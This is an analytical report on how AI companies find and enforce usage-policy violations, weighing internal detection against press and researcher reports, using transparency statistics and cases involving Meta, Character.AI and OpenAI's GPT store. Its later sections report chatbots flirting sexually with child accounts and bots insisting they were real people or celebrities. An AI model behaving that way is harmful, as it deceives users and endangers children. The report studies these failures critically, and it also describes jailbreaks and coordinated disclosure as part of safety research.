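# Press and researcher reports as triggers for AI companies' safety enforcement

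## How a violation reaches the people who can act on it

Companies that build AI systems, and the platforms that host products made with them, publish usage policies that set out what people may use those systems for and what the systems may produce. A company can enforce these policies only after someone notices a violation. Its own software or staff may find it, or someone outside the company may report it, such as a user, regulator, academic or journalist. How often each route leads to enforcement matters to anyone deciding how much outside scrutiny AI companies need.

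### The rules and whom they bind

OpenAI's *Usage policies*, which took effect in their current form on November 20, 2026, forbid customers of the ChatGPT maker to use its services for weapons development, sexual images of people who did not consent, political campaigning, real-money gambling and academic dishonesty, among other things. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* for its Claude models is similar. It applies to people who use the company's own apps, developers and businesses whose software calls Claude, customers who reach Claude through a cloud provider, and the end users of those businesses' products. A student using a tutoring app built on Claude falls under Anthropic's rules even if the student has never heard of the company.

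If a company's own chatbot produces something it should not, there may be no customer to ban. OpenAI distinguishes its usage policies from its "model policies", which concern the model's output. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) also describes its Model Spec as the company's principles for how its models should behave. Fixing a breach of these rules means retraining a model, adding a filter or withdrawing a feature, and the decision may fall to the product team that shipped the feature.

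OpenAI used to check outside developers in advance. According to its policy changelog, it stopped making them wait for approval in October 2022, and two weeks later it stopped asking them to register their applications, promising "automated and manual methods to monitor for policy violations" instead. A few uses still need prior approval, such as national security work and services that pass on direct access to the models. For nearly everything else, the company looks for violations after the product is live, so enforcement depends heavily on detection.

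An enforcement action is any step a company takes under its rules. Anthropic may warn a user, or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate an account. OpenAI also has narrower measures for custom GPTs, the tailored versions of ChatGPT that users build and share through a store. Its 2024 report under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, says OpenAI can keep a GPT off the store's home page, remove it from the store, or hide it from everyone but its creator. In severe cases, OpenAI may also ban a violent user's other accounts, and it notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others.

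Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting*. The total includes bans for violating its terms of service and supported-regions rules as well as its usage policy. Users filed 398,000 appeals in the same months, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans.

### The channels

In internal detection, the company finds the violation itself. Its simplest tool is hash matching, in which software reduces a known illegal image to a short fingerprint, called a hash, and compares each new upload with a database of these fingerprints. This method recognises only images that someone has already identified. For unfamiliar material, companies use classifiers, which are models they train to sort text or images into categories of harm. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material 12,614 reports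 from hash matching and 2,018 from its classifier for new images. A count of catches is not enough to calculate a system's recall, which is the share of all violations it catches, because missed violations leave no record.

After software flags a conversation at OpenAI, a trained reviewer reads it in context, looks for patterns over time, and then dismisses the case, bans the user or passes it on for a deeper investigation. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an older statement to the UK government, describes human reviews that staff "raise, prioritise, and queue" under rules and thresholds. Because cases wait in a queue, a company can know of a violation, in the sense that software flagged it or an employee filed a ticket, long before anyone with authority looks at it.

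Staff also look for violations without waiting for a flag. OpenAI's 2024 report describes human investigators who search particular services for particular harms, such as activity that could be used to defraud people.

Users can report a violation by pressing a report button or filling in a web form. Anyone in the EU can also send a notice, a formal report of allegedly illegal content, through a channel that the Digital Services Act requires. Companies must give priority to notices from trusted flaggers, which are organisations officially recognised under that law. For technical flaws, Anthropic listed four routes in August 2025: a disclosure form for security holes, private bug bounties (programmes that pay people for finding flaws), an email address for safety problems and jailbreaks, and informal contact with researchers. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards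 are meant to block. Researchers who find one often report it privately and publish only after the company has had time to fix it, a practice called coordinated disclosure.

Researchers who look for flaws uninvited may break the rules they are helping to enforce. OpenAI's policy prohibits "unsolicited safety testing", and Anthropic's prohibits jailbreaking without prior authorisation. These researchers risk a ban unless the company offers a safe harbour, a promise not to ban or sue people who test in good faith.

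The choice of reporting channel can also determine the outcome. *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024) compared two channels on X, formerly Twitter, using the same kind of AI-made nude images. Researchers reported some images under the platform's policy against non-consensual nudity and others as copyright infringement under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law. X removed the images reported for copyright infringement and temporarily suspended all five accounts in that group. It left the other images up, and the five accounts in the nudity group faced no consequences.

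### What happens to a press inquiry

A press inquiry is a journalist's request for comment. It usually arrives before publication, names specific violations and sets a deadline, and it goes to the communications staff instead of the moderation queue. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* does not list the press as a channel, though its "external notices" may include press reports. Anthropic's four routes do not include the press either. But Meta's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* (2026) counts reports from media organisations as credible signs that a person in an intimate image did not consent to its publication.

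The best first-hand account of the routing also comes from Facebook, in 2018. James Mitchell, who led the company's Risk and Response team, told Vice that one of its main routes for urgent cases was "a press escalations channel". Any question a journalist asked the press team about posts or ads went into that channel, because staff knew it was sensitive and urgent. Material flagged this way often took less time to reach the people who could remove it than material reported by an ordinary user.

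Reporters at Vice described the same exchange from their side. When a journalist finds offending content and asks for comment, the company asks for examples, deletes them, and then declines to comment or sends a vague reply. Sometimes it deletes the content and never replies. The reporters had begun to withhold links for this reason. While timing how long neo-Nazi videos stayed on YouTube, they refused to give the company the links it requested. YouTube still removed most of the videos quickly after the article appeared.

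Sophie Zhang was a data scientist who tracked fake political accounts at Facebook until the company fired her in September 2020. BuzzFeed News published parts of the memo she wrote on her last day. She had seen the priority of cases "shoot up when others start threatening to go to the press". A leader in her organisation had told her that her work on elections was not having much impact, arguing that a meaningful problem would have become a "press fire" by itself. *Consideration of governments draft Online Safety Bill* (2021), by the Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill, records the evidence she gave to the UK Parliament a year later. She gave two reasons why Facebook cared about harm to democracy at all: its employees need to sleep at night, and the harm can produce news articles that reduce its ability to make money.

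Zhang had just lost her job when she wrote the memo, and Facebook replied that it investigates each issue carefully before it acts. But Mitchell had no grievance and was speaking at the company's headquarters, and both described cases moving faster when a journalist was involved. It seems fair to infer that AI developers work the same way, since their communications staff receive the same kind of email with the same kind of deadline, but the evidence comes from social media companies several years ago.

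### What an outside report can change

Sometimes a report reveals a violation the company did not know about. In February 2019 a NATO researcher told Facebook of fake Russian activity around a prominent US politician and mentioned a plan to brief Congress the next day. Zhang says Facebook had missed the activity, which she then quickly investigated and removed. A report can also lead to the discovery of a much larger violation. In 2020, after press reports about fake accounts engaging with posts on the Spanish Health Ministry's page, Zhang helped to find and remove 672,000 fake accounts that were acting on similar targets around the world.

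In other cases the company already knows, and an outside report raises the violation's priority. In Zhang's best-known case, she found thousands of fake accounts and pages promoting the president of Honduras, reported them and briefed a vice-president. She told Parliament that everyone agreed the situation was terrible, but not that it deserved priority. Facebook began investigating after nine months and carried out the takedown after eleven and a half. A reporter's email might well have shortened the wait, even though Facebook would have learned little from it.

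Finally, a report may change the policy itself, which is the only remedy when a company has reviewed something and decided that its rules allow it. Meta made that decision about an AI-generated Instagram video that imitated a woman and showed her underwear, and left the post up for adults. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review such decisions, overturned it in June 2026. In *Non-Public Figures Need More Protection Over Sexualized Deepfakes*, the Board argued that this kind of AI-generated impersonation is non-consensual by default and asked Meta to write that into its policy. Meta agreed to take the video down. In September, it said that it did not believe the policy change was operationally feasible but was still assessing the idea.

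Outside reports can feed a company's internal detection. In July 2024 the Board ruled on AI-made nude images of two public figures, one American and one Indian. Meta had relied on media reports to add the American image to the bank against which its software matches new uploads. According to the Oversight Board's *New Decision Addresses Meta’s Rules on Non-Consensual Deepfake Intimate Images*, Meta left out the Indian image, which had no such coverage, until the Board asked why. Later copies of the American image that the software caught would look like internal detection in any statistic, although the press had supplied the lead. Private people whose cases get no press coverage mostly have to find and report the copies themselves.

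### Grading the evidence

An external trigger is a report from outside the company without which an enforcement action would not have happened, or would have happened at a different time. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the report, so the evidence for a trigger has to come from dates and from what the company admits. This evidence falls into four grades, listed from strongest to weakest.

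1. The company says that the inquiry prompted the action. Few companies enjoy admitting that a reporter found what they had missed, so the admission is credible when it comes.
2. The action falls between the inquiry and publication. Suppose that a company's own systems were sure to find a violation within the next six months, with every day equally likely. The chance of their finding it in the two days between a reporter's email and the article would be about one in ninety. Coincidence becomes a better explanation if the company was already in the middle of a sweep, or if users were complaining at the same time.
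3. The action follows publication. By then lawmakers, advertisers and thousands of readers may have written in too, and it is hard to say which of them the company was answering. YouTube's removal of the neo-Nazi videos belongs in this grade.
4. The company says that it had already acted. If true, this rules the inquiry out as the trigger, though an earlier report from someone else may still lie behind the action. The company usually holds the only records that could settle the point.

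Outsiders can also influence enforcement without reporting anything. Carrier Management (2025) carried a Reuters investigation of internal Meta documents about fraudulent advertising in Japan. Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names people used to find scam ads in the company's public Ad Library, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted ads that looked fraudulent. According to the documents, the aim was to make such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". The searches did remove some fraudulent ads, but staff chose them based on where they expected outsiders to look.

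### Three views

In 2018, Vice reporters acknowledged that moderators and algorithms catch the vast majority of violations, but observed that many of the most prominent decisions seemed to come only after publicity. Both can be true of the same company, and much of the disagreement is about which deserves more weight. One view is that internal detection accounts for nearly all enforcement, and reports from journalists and researchers lead to only a tiny share of what companies remove or ban. A second is that outside exposure drives the actions that matter, because most enforcement is routine, while serious failures, including those in a company's own products, tend to go unaddressed until an outsider reports them. A third is that exposure works only when backed by legal or financial pressure, so a story with no prospect of a fine, a lawsuit or lost business gets little more than a press office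 statement.

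## The view that internal detection does nearly all the work

The simplest argument for this view is that Anthropic bans too many accounts for press inquiries to explain more than a small share. Its 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026 come to about 63,000 a day. Even if journalists sent the company ten inquiries every day and each one led to a hundred bans, a level of successful reporting that is hard to imagine for any AI company, those inquiries would explain only 1.6% of the total.

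Outsiders can also see less of what happens on a chatbot than on social media. Anyone can read and report a public Facebook post, but conversations with Claude are private, so if someone is using it to write scam emails, usually only the company can notice. In its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), Anthropic describes running several classifiers at once, each built to detect one kind of harm, "while the main conversation flows naturally". Outsiders can test a chatbot themselves and browse public areas such as OpenAI's store of custom GPTs, but they can't see what other people are asking. On this argument, internal detection should account for an even larger share of enforcement at an AI developer than at a social media company.

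### What the AI developers publish

Anthropic does not say how it found the violations behind its bans, but it does give a breakdown for child safety. Hash matching and the classifier for new images produced 97% of the 15,079 reports it sent to the US clearing house in the first half of 2026. Another 193 reports concern grooming, trafficking and similar offences, and the published figures do not account for the other 254. Even if outsiders had prompted all 447 of these, they would have prompted only 3% of the total.

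This is the best number in the companies' favour, but it comes from an unusual category. Hash matching needs a database of known images, and nothing comparable exists for harms such as a chatbot encouraging a user's delusions.

OpenAI sent the same clearing house 126,597 reports in those six months, more than eight times Anthropic's number, covering 126,226 pieces of content, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page. OpenAI does not break the reports down by detection method. Software probably found most of this material too, but the total alone can't confirm that.

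Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025, and the total grew almost seventeenfold in a year, to 11.4 million. But the company also widened what it counts. In August 2025, its description of the total mentioned only usage policy violations, whereas the total now also includes terms-of-service and supported-region bans. Someone who signs up from an unsupported country now counts the same as someone who tries to get help with a weapon. Anthropic doesn't publish a breakdown, so safety enforcement could account for most of the 11.4 million bans or only a minority.

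Appeals give a rough check on the accuracy of bans. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic received 35,000 appeals and overturned about 1,000 bans, or 3%. A year later the rate was 11%. Both rates are approximate because some appeals concern bans from an earlier period. The systems may have become less precise, the newly included violations may be easier to get wrong, or reviewers may have become more generous. Overturned bans were still only 0.4% of all bans in the period, but the error rate is at least that high, since the great majority of banned users never appealed.

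### The largest platforms

Social media companies publish more detailed figures because the Digital Services Act requires them to. A platform that removes a post or suspends an account in the EU must send the user a statement of reasons, a short record of what it did and why. It must also send a copy to a public database run by the European Commission. Platforms also publish transparency reports with totals, twice a year if they have more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Anthropic calculates that its EU audience is well below that threshold.

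*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) covers all 630 million statements of reasons that the eight largest social media platforms filed in the database for the second half of 2025. It compares them with the platforms' first transparency reports to use the Commission's new standard templates. Both sources separate own-initiative actions from those that follow a notice, and count notices from trusted flaggers separately. In the table, the first number in each pair comes from the database and the second from the company's report. The own-initiative figures are in millions and cover violations of the platforms' own terms, which account for nearly all such actions.

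| Platform | Own-initiative actions (millions) | Actions after a notice | Actions after a trusted flagger's notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 / 171.81 | 186,213 / 155,213 | 809 / 1,116 |
| Instagram | 53.09 / 55.92 | 81,599 / 89,275 | 208 / 476 |
| TikTok | 169.18 / 258.69 | 59,412 / 95,993 | 163 / 120 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 / 184.34 | 335 / 1,362 | none / 362 |
| YouTube, user content | 0.17 / 29.95 | 210,933 / 418,761 (all YouTube) | 1 / 84 (all YouTube) |
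| YouTube, ads | 48.98 / 48.25 | | |
| Snapchat | 0.69 / 19.79 | 1,755,538 / 2,961 | 390 / 407 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 / 4.01 | 24,570 / 484 | none / none |
| X | none / 20.87 | none / 388,095 | none / 922 |

Based on its database counts, 99.9% of Facebook's 184.06 million statements were for actions it took on its own initiative, and 0.1% were for actions prompted by notices. Trusted flaggers, despite their legal priority, led to about one action in every 228,000.

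The figures in the companies' reports strongly support the view that internal detection accounts for nearly all enforcement. The eight platforms together took about 794 million actions on their own initiative, 1.15 million after notices and roughly 3,500 after notices from trusted flaggers. X had the largest share of actions from notices, at 1.8%.

These figures are less reliable than they look because the two sources, which are supposed to describe the same actions, differ widely for several platforms. In Snapchat's database entries, 72% of its actions followed a notice, compared with about 0.015% in its report. LinkedIn reported 4 million own-initiative actions but filed 150,000 in the database. X reported 20.87 million such actions and filed none in the database.

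Trujillo and colleagues suspect that some companies prepare the two disclosures through partly separate processes, perhaps with different teams. They scored the quality of each on a scale from 1 to 5, and X received 1.00 for its database entries and 4.67 for its report. X also marked almost all of its entries as "synthetic media", the label for material such as AI-generated images, while TikTok never used that label in 169 million entries. Anyone who searched the database for AI-made content would conclude that nearly all of it was on X.

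For Facebook, this should do little damage to the companies' case, because the share of actions that followed notices is 0.10% in one source and 0.09% in the other. Its two own-initiative totals do differ by 12 million actions, about 65 times the number it took after notices, so quoting shares to four decimal places is pointless. For Snapchat, the damage depends on which source is used. Trujillo and colleagues found the reports generally more complete and consistent than the database, and in the reports the own-initiative share is above 98% on every platform, which is probably close to the true share by volume.

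A platform may receive few notices for reasons other than good internal detection. Trujillo and colleagues cite earlier research which found that notice forms often ask users to classify a post under the law, which most people have no training to do, and that trusted flaggers have limited resources. If a platform made its form harder to use, it would receive fewer notices, and its own-initiative share would rise.

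An own-initiative action can also be slow. In the second half of 2025, the median gap at Pinterest between the creation of a post and the decision on it was 372 days. By contrast, *The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) audited the database's first 100 days and found that TikTok took 89% of its actions on the day the content appeared, a speed no journalist could match. An image that Pinterest removes after a year online and a video that TikTok removes within the hour each count as one own-initiative action.

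### Where a removal after a press inquiry would appear

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) defines an action in the reports as own-initiative if no order from a national authority and no notice through the Digital Services Act's formal channel came before it. An email from a journalist to the press office, or from an academic to the safety team, is neither. If a reporter sends a platform a list of fifty accounts selling AI-generated nude images and the platform removes them that afternoon, all fifty removals are reported as own-initiative.

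The "own-initiative" category may also contain many ordinary user reports. Facebook has about 262 million monthly users in the EU, so 186,000 actions after notices is about seven for every 10,000 users over six months. People surely report content far more often than that. The likely explanation is that most people who report content cite a breach of Facebook's rules instead of using the legal channel, and Facebook then counts any resulting removal as its own initiative. If so, the category is a poor measure of what Facebook's own systems find, even leaving aside removals prompted by journalists.

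OpenAI uses the Commission's definition for its own services. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, which covers ChatGPT, its search feature, custom GPTs, a developer forum and the first version of the Sora video generator, adds that these measures "reflect both proactive and reactive enforcement". OpenAI doesn't explain what the reactive enforcement responds to. It can't be formal notices or government orders, because those have their own categories, and OpenAI received no government orders of this type in 2025. It could be press inquiries and emails from researchers, or "reactive" could just mean that OpenAI acted after a violation instead of blocking it in advance.

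OpenAI's own-initiative total is also hard to interpret because one violation can add several actions to it. If OpenAI removes a GPT and closes its maker's account, for example, it counts two actions. It also classifies warnings to users as suspensions of the service.

The public database offers a slightly better chance of spotting an external trigger. The European Commission's *API and Schema*, the technical guide for companies that submit entries, requires each entry to give one of four sources: a formal notice, a trusted flagger, "other type of notification" or the platform's "own voluntary initiative". A removal after a press inquiry fits the third option, and an optional field can name whoever raised the problem. The same removal could therefore be correctly recorded as an outside notification in the database and as own-initiative in the company's report.

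Facebook seems to hardly use the third option, "other type of notification". After allowing for rounding, its own-initiative, notice and trusted-flagger counts leave at most about 13,000 of its 184 million entries unaccounted for. Even if press inquiries prompted all of these, they would make up only 0.007% of the total. This would show that press inquiries lead to very few of Facebook's entries if its staff reliably chose "other type of notification" after an email from a reporter. But nobody outside the company can tell whether they do, and an employee who has just looked at the account and decided to remove it could easily choose "own voluntary initiative" instead. X, by contrast, filed no entries under the other three sources, so all of its roughly 220,000 entries must be under "other".

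Matching entries to news stories one at a time would be difficult. The database gives the day of each action but not the hour, so it can't show whether a platform acted before or after an email that arrived the same day. It also leaves out the content itself, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Entries drop out of the search page after six months, and the Commission takes the daily files offline after eighteen.

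For AI developers, the more serious gap is that these records cover only restrictions on users. Suppose a newspaper shows that a chatbot gives children dangerous advice, and the developer retrains the model or withdraws a feature. The company has not restricted anyone's account or content, so it has no statement of reasons to send and no action to count. Anthropic notes that only some aspects of its Claude.ai service fall under the law, and that the Commission's templates are "not always suitable" for such a service. Failures in a company's own product are also the easiest for outsiders to find, since they only have to use it. The statistics therefore leave out much of the enforcement that press reports are most likely to affect.

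### Threat reports

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish threat reports describing particular groups of users they have banned, such as hackers, scammers or government propagandists. These reports are far more detailed than any statistic, so the companies could easily use them to disclose who first noticed each group. Neither company's transparency page gives the number of investigations that began with an outside tip.

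A case from June 2026 shows how little a reader can learn from a report's narrative about what triggered enforcement. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes the company's ban on a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. The users wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese and asked for batches of short comments and political cartoons criticising US tariffs and technology policy. One user described their social media accounts as a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform. OpenAI traced the output to X accounts that looked fake and whose posts mostly drew little or no response. It also linked them to a wider network that had been falsely claiming since late 2025 that hackers had stolen ChatGPT users' data.

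OpenAI does not say how the investigation began. A classifier may have flagged the prompts, someone at the company may have seen the false claims on X about a data breach and traced them to the ChatGPT accounts, or a researcher may have sent a tip. OpenAI cites earlier research by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute and the security firm Mandiant on similar campaigns against mining companies, but it doesn't credit either with a tip.

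A full count of the tips credited in all such reports would still give only a minimum. A company might leave out a tip because the source asked for anonymity, because its investigators were already looking at the accounts, or because the account reads better without it. Companies also choose which cases to write up, and there is no reason to expect them to resemble the millions of other bans.

### Violations that nobody finds

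All the figures so far count enforcement actions and leave out violations that led to none. This omission is the biggest weakness in the argument from volume.

Let D be the number of violations that a company's own systems find, N the number it acts on after a report from outside, and V the number of all violations on the service. The own-initiative share is D / (D + N), and recall is D / V. Since V does not appear in the first formula, the share can be close to 100% when outsiders find very little, whether the systems catch nearly everything or nearly nothing.

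Three imaginary platforms each have a million violations. On each platform, the company's own systems find 999 of every 1,000 violations that the company acts on.

| Recall | Found by the company's systems | Found through outside reports | Never found | Own-initiative share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 950,000 | 951 | 49,049 | 99.9% |
| 0.52 | 520,000 | 521 | 479,479 | 99.9% |
| 0.0015 | 1,500 | 2 | 998,498 | 99.9% |

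A reader who saw only the last column would think the three were equally good at enforcing their rules.

Companies use the Commission's templates to report how well their automated moderation performs, and Trujillo and colleagues collected the figures for the second half of 2025. Facebook reported a recall of 0.52 and Instagram 0.73. The other platforms reported figures between 0.87 and 0.99, except for YouTube, which reported 0.9996 for ads and 0.0015 for everything else.

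Taken at face value, Facebook's number means that its automated systems miss about half of all violations. If that applied to everything it moderates, its 172 million own-initiative actions would imply about 330 million violations, with some 159 million missed. Notices led to only 155,000 actions, about one for every thousand missed violations. In this calculation, outsiders also miss nearly everything that Facebook's systems miss, so low recall doesn't by itself support the rival view that outsiders do the important work.

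However, these numbers are too uncertain to rely on heavily. YouTube reported about 30 million own-initiative actions on user content. With a recall of 0.0015, that would imply 20 billion violations in six months, or more than 40 for every monthly user in the EU, which can't be right. One possible explanation is that the regulation asks about "automatically removed content", so if YouTube's software flags a video and an employee then removes it, the company may count that as a miss for the software. YouTube also gave ranges instead of single values, so 0.0015 is presumably a midpoint. The platforms may well be measuring different things under the same name, in which case comparing Facebook's 0.52 with TikTok's 0.94 would be a mistake.

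The accuracy figures reported beside recall are even less informative. Accuracy is the share of all decisions the system gets right, including decisions to leave content alone, so when violations are rare, a system can miss half of them and still have almost perfect accuracy. YouTube reported 98.9% accuracy for user content. If that figure comes from the same sample as its recall, about 1.1% of the sample broke the rules, and a program that never flagged anything would also have been right 98.9% of the time. Facebook's accuracy rounds to 100%, although its recall is 0.52.

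Recall is also hard to measure for the harms people worry about most. Reviewers normally label a random sample of content and check how many of the violations the software caught. If one item in a hundred breaks the rules, a sample of 10,000 will contain about 100 violations, enough to estimate recall to within about ten percentage points. If the rate is one in 100,000, reviewers would have to read ten million items to reach the same precision. A company's overall recall figure therefore mostly reflects common violations such as spam. Its figure for a rare harm such as bioweapons advice, if it has one, probably rests on test cases written by its own staff. Studies of incident databases start from known harms instead, but they also have gaps.

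Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI puts a recall figure next to the ban and child-safety totals on its transparency page. Without one, a rise from 690,000 bans to 11.4 million could mean either that Anthropic is catching a larger share of violations or that violations grew faster than its ability to catch them.

The European Commission also asks for a measure of exposure, which would avoid part of this problem. A platform might estimate what percentage of all views went to content that broke its rules. Because the company can sample from everything that people saw, the estimate includes violations it never acted on, and it doesn't go up just because the company removed more spam. This works well for social media, where the harm of a post depends a good deal on how many people see it, but much less well for chatbots. A conversation in which a model helps someone plan an attack is seen by one person,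 so it would barely change a percentage of views.

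## The view that outside exposure drives the actions that matter

People who hold this view seldom dispute the volume figures. They object that a count gives a deleted spam account the same weight as a chatbot that makes sexual advances to children. Journalists, consumer groups and some legislators point instead to specific, publicly visible cases that already broke the company's own rules but stayed up until someone outside the company asked about them.

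These details matter because a company doesn't need a tip to find a public violation, and it can't say it was still deciding whether to allow something its rules already prohibit. If the violation has been up for months, the company's systems have had many chances to catch it, so a removal within days of a reporter's email is unlikely to be a coincidence.

Such violations can be easy to find. In March 2025, Megan Garcia was suing Character.AI, a service where users build and share chatbot characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. According to Fortune (2025), she found a bot based on him on the platform, and her lawyers then found several more with a simple search of the company's app. Although Character.AI was already defending the lawsuit, it had either not run the same search or not acted on the results.

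### An argument first made about social media

For *The New Governors* (2018), Kate Klonick interviewed former platform executives to explain how Facebook, Twitter and YouTube moderate what people post. In her account, media coverage does little by itself to change a platform's policies, but platforms have responded when many users joined in or a public figure got involved.

Klonick's best example is from September 2016. The Norwegian author Tom Egeland posted a famous Vietnam War photograph of a nine-year-old girl running naked from a napalm attack, and Facebook removed it. Facebook then removed the copies posted by a newspaper editor and by Norway's prime minister. The editor printed an open letter to Mark Zuckerberg on his front page, and within hours Facebook admitted a mistake and promised to rewrite the rule. Klonick, who had asked a former head of content policy at Facebook, thinks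 the company had probably removed the same picture thousands of times before. As far as she knew, Facebook had never restored it for anyone less prominent.

The threshold for acting on individual posts seems to have been much lower. In 2012 the writer Soraya Chemaly emailed Facebook's chief operating officer about pages that depicted rape and battery of women, and got an immediate reply. Monika Bickert, Facebook's head of global policy management, told Klonick that if the media had reported something and it was still up, "we want to hear about it". On this account, an email can be enough to get particular posts taken down, but rules change only after a public row. The AI cases since 2024 mostly fit this account of individual items, but Meta changed a rule in response to a reporter's questions, before the public knew the rule existed.

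### Meta's chatbots

AI Studio is Meta's tool for making chatbot characters and sharing them on Instagram and its other apps. On a Saturday in April 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that some of these characters talked about sex with accounts registered to children. Some of the characters used celebrity voices licensed to Meta. 404 Media's *Instagram Is Blocking Minors from Accessing Chatbot Platform AI Studio* reports that by Tuesday morning, accounts registered to users under 18 got an error page when they tried to open AI Studio, while adult accounts could still open it.

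Meta sharply curbed explicit audio conversations in the celebrities' voices while the Journal was still reporting the story, which puts that step in grade 2. Meta's reply brings it close to grade 1. A spokesman called the Journal's use of the product "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical", but added that Meta had taken measures against "other individuals who want to spend hours manipulating our products". The word "other" implies that the Journal's reporters were among those individuals, which makes the statement an admission of sorts.

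The block on minors followed publication, so it belongs in grade 3. The timing was still unlikely to be a coincidence, because Meta had been moving in the opposite direction and probably wouldn't have closed a product to teenagers for its own reasons. In March, its head of generative AI safety had told a conference that safety guardrails had been an "overcorrection" and that companies were starting to roll some of them back.

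Four months later Reuters obtained "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that defined acceptable chatbot behaviour for the staff and contractors who build and train its products. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows* carried the Reuters investigation. The standards allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Reuters sent questions in early August 2025 and published on August 14. Meta confirmed the document was authentic and said it had removed the passages after receiving the questions. This is grade 1 evidence, and the inquiry changed the rule before any public outcry.

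Meta said the passages were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which already prohibited content that sexualises children. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, conceded that enforcement had been inconsistent. But Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the standards, as had its chief ethicist. Reviewers and classifiers that use a document like this to define acceptable behaviour can't flag what it permits. Somebody has to notice that the document is wrong, and nobody at Meta with the power to change it had done so before Reuters asked.

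The correction was also partial. Stone said Meta had not revised other passages Reuters had flagged, and the company declined to share the new version. One section of the standards allowed the chatbot to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and Meta had no comment on that example.

US senator Edward Markey (2025) used the episode to make the general argument in a letter to Zuckerberg. He had asked Meta in September 2023 to keep minors away from its chatbots, and Meta had disregarded him. He wrote that the company had left its guidelines alone until the Reuters report made them public. His timing is slightly off, since Meta says it removed the passages after Reuters asked about them and before the article appeared. This hardly helps Meta, because the removal still followed outside questions.

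On January 23, 2026, nearly 28 months after Markey's first letter, Meta announced a worldwide pause on teenagers' access to its AI characters until it had a new version with parental controls. Teenagers could still use its main chatbot, Meta AI. Press coverage is a weak explanation for this pause. According to Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters* (2026), the Federal Trade Commission and the Texas attorney general had already opened investigations, and a child-safety lawsuit brought by New Mexico was due to go to trial within weeks. The Reuters story had prompted some of this official attention, but that attention had continued for five months before Meta announced the pause.

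### The celebrity bots

Later in August 2025, Reuters published another investigation, which KSL ran as *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission*. Reporters spent several weeks testing dozens of chatbots on Meta's platforms that used celebrities' names and likenesses. The bots often insisted they were the real people and routinely made sexual advances. Some produced photorealistic pictures of the celebrities in lingerie. A bot of a 16-year-old actor produced a shirtless image of him.

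Meta deleted about a dozen of the bots shortly before the story came out, and Stone declined to comment on the removals. This is grade 2. Stone had told Reuters that celebrity characters were acceptable if the company labelled them as parodies, and some of the deleted bots were labelled, so Meta's stated rules might have allowed them to stay. It's hard to see why an internal system would have removed them that week.

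Users had made many of the bots, but a product leader in Meta's generative AI division had made at least three, including two of Taylor Swift. She had also made bots of other characters. Meta removed her bots shortly after Reuters began trying them out. Stone said she had created them for product testing, so the test may have been ending anyway. Meta may also have noticed the reporters' accounts before it received any questions. But the company must have had the means to find bots that its own employee had made, and hers had stayed up through more than 10 million interactions.

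### Bots that a search would find

Character.AI has gone through the same sequence more than once. In October 2024, a small San Francisco outlet found at least sixteen chatbots based on the Sandy Hook school shooter and twenty based on the Uvalde shooter on the service. Several let users re-enact the massacres. The outlet also found six chatbots, with more than 600,000 chats in total, that simulated parties thrown by Sean Combs, the music producer then facing sex-trafficking allegations. Character.AI's terms of service already prohibited impersonation, excessive violence and the sexual exploitation of minors.

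Gazetteer SF's *Chatbot service Character.ai takes down school shooting, 'Diddy party' simulators* ran on a Wednesday. By Thursday afternoon, Character.AI had removed the simulators, along with bots of Jeffrey Epstein, Harvey Weinstein and Eva Braun. The company had not replied to the inquiry before publication, so this case is grade 3. A spokesperson said afterwards that Character.AI moderates "both proactively and in response to user reports", and did not mention the press.

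This was partly true. The reporter could not find a bot of another well-known mass killer, and the service blocked almost every reply from a bot named after Hitler. The company plainly had filters and lists, but it also had an estimated 18 million characters, and its lists did not include the two school shooters.

A year later the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, found a character called "Bestie Epstein" that went on flirting with its reporter after she said she was a child. The Bureau's *A Jeffrey Epstein chatbot flirting with children* also describes a "therapist" bot that insisted it was real. Character.AI took down several of the bots the Bureau flagged, according to the BBC's *Character.ai to ban teens from talking to its AI chatbots*. Epstein had been among the names in the 2024 removals, so Character.AI already knew before the Bureau's report that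 users might build such a bot.

OpenAI's store of custom GPTs has a similar history. In 2024 Gizmodo sent OpenAI a list of more than 100 GPTs that appeared to break its rules. By the time the article appeared, the company had removed the pornography generators, deepfake tools and sports-betting advisers. This is grade 2. Researchers have since tested the store more systematically. *Towards Safer Chatbots* (2025) describes a program that collects custom GPTs, sends them prompts designed to test particular rules, and judges the answers automatically. The OECD's *Over Half of Custom ChatGPT Assistants Violate OpenAI Policies, Study Finds* (2026) reports that 58.7% were in violation and that the findings led to the removal of some of them. That percentage measures what GPTs can be induced to do, and many of the failures were probably ordinary assistants that answered a question they should have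 refused, which is a lesser fault than being built to generate pornography.

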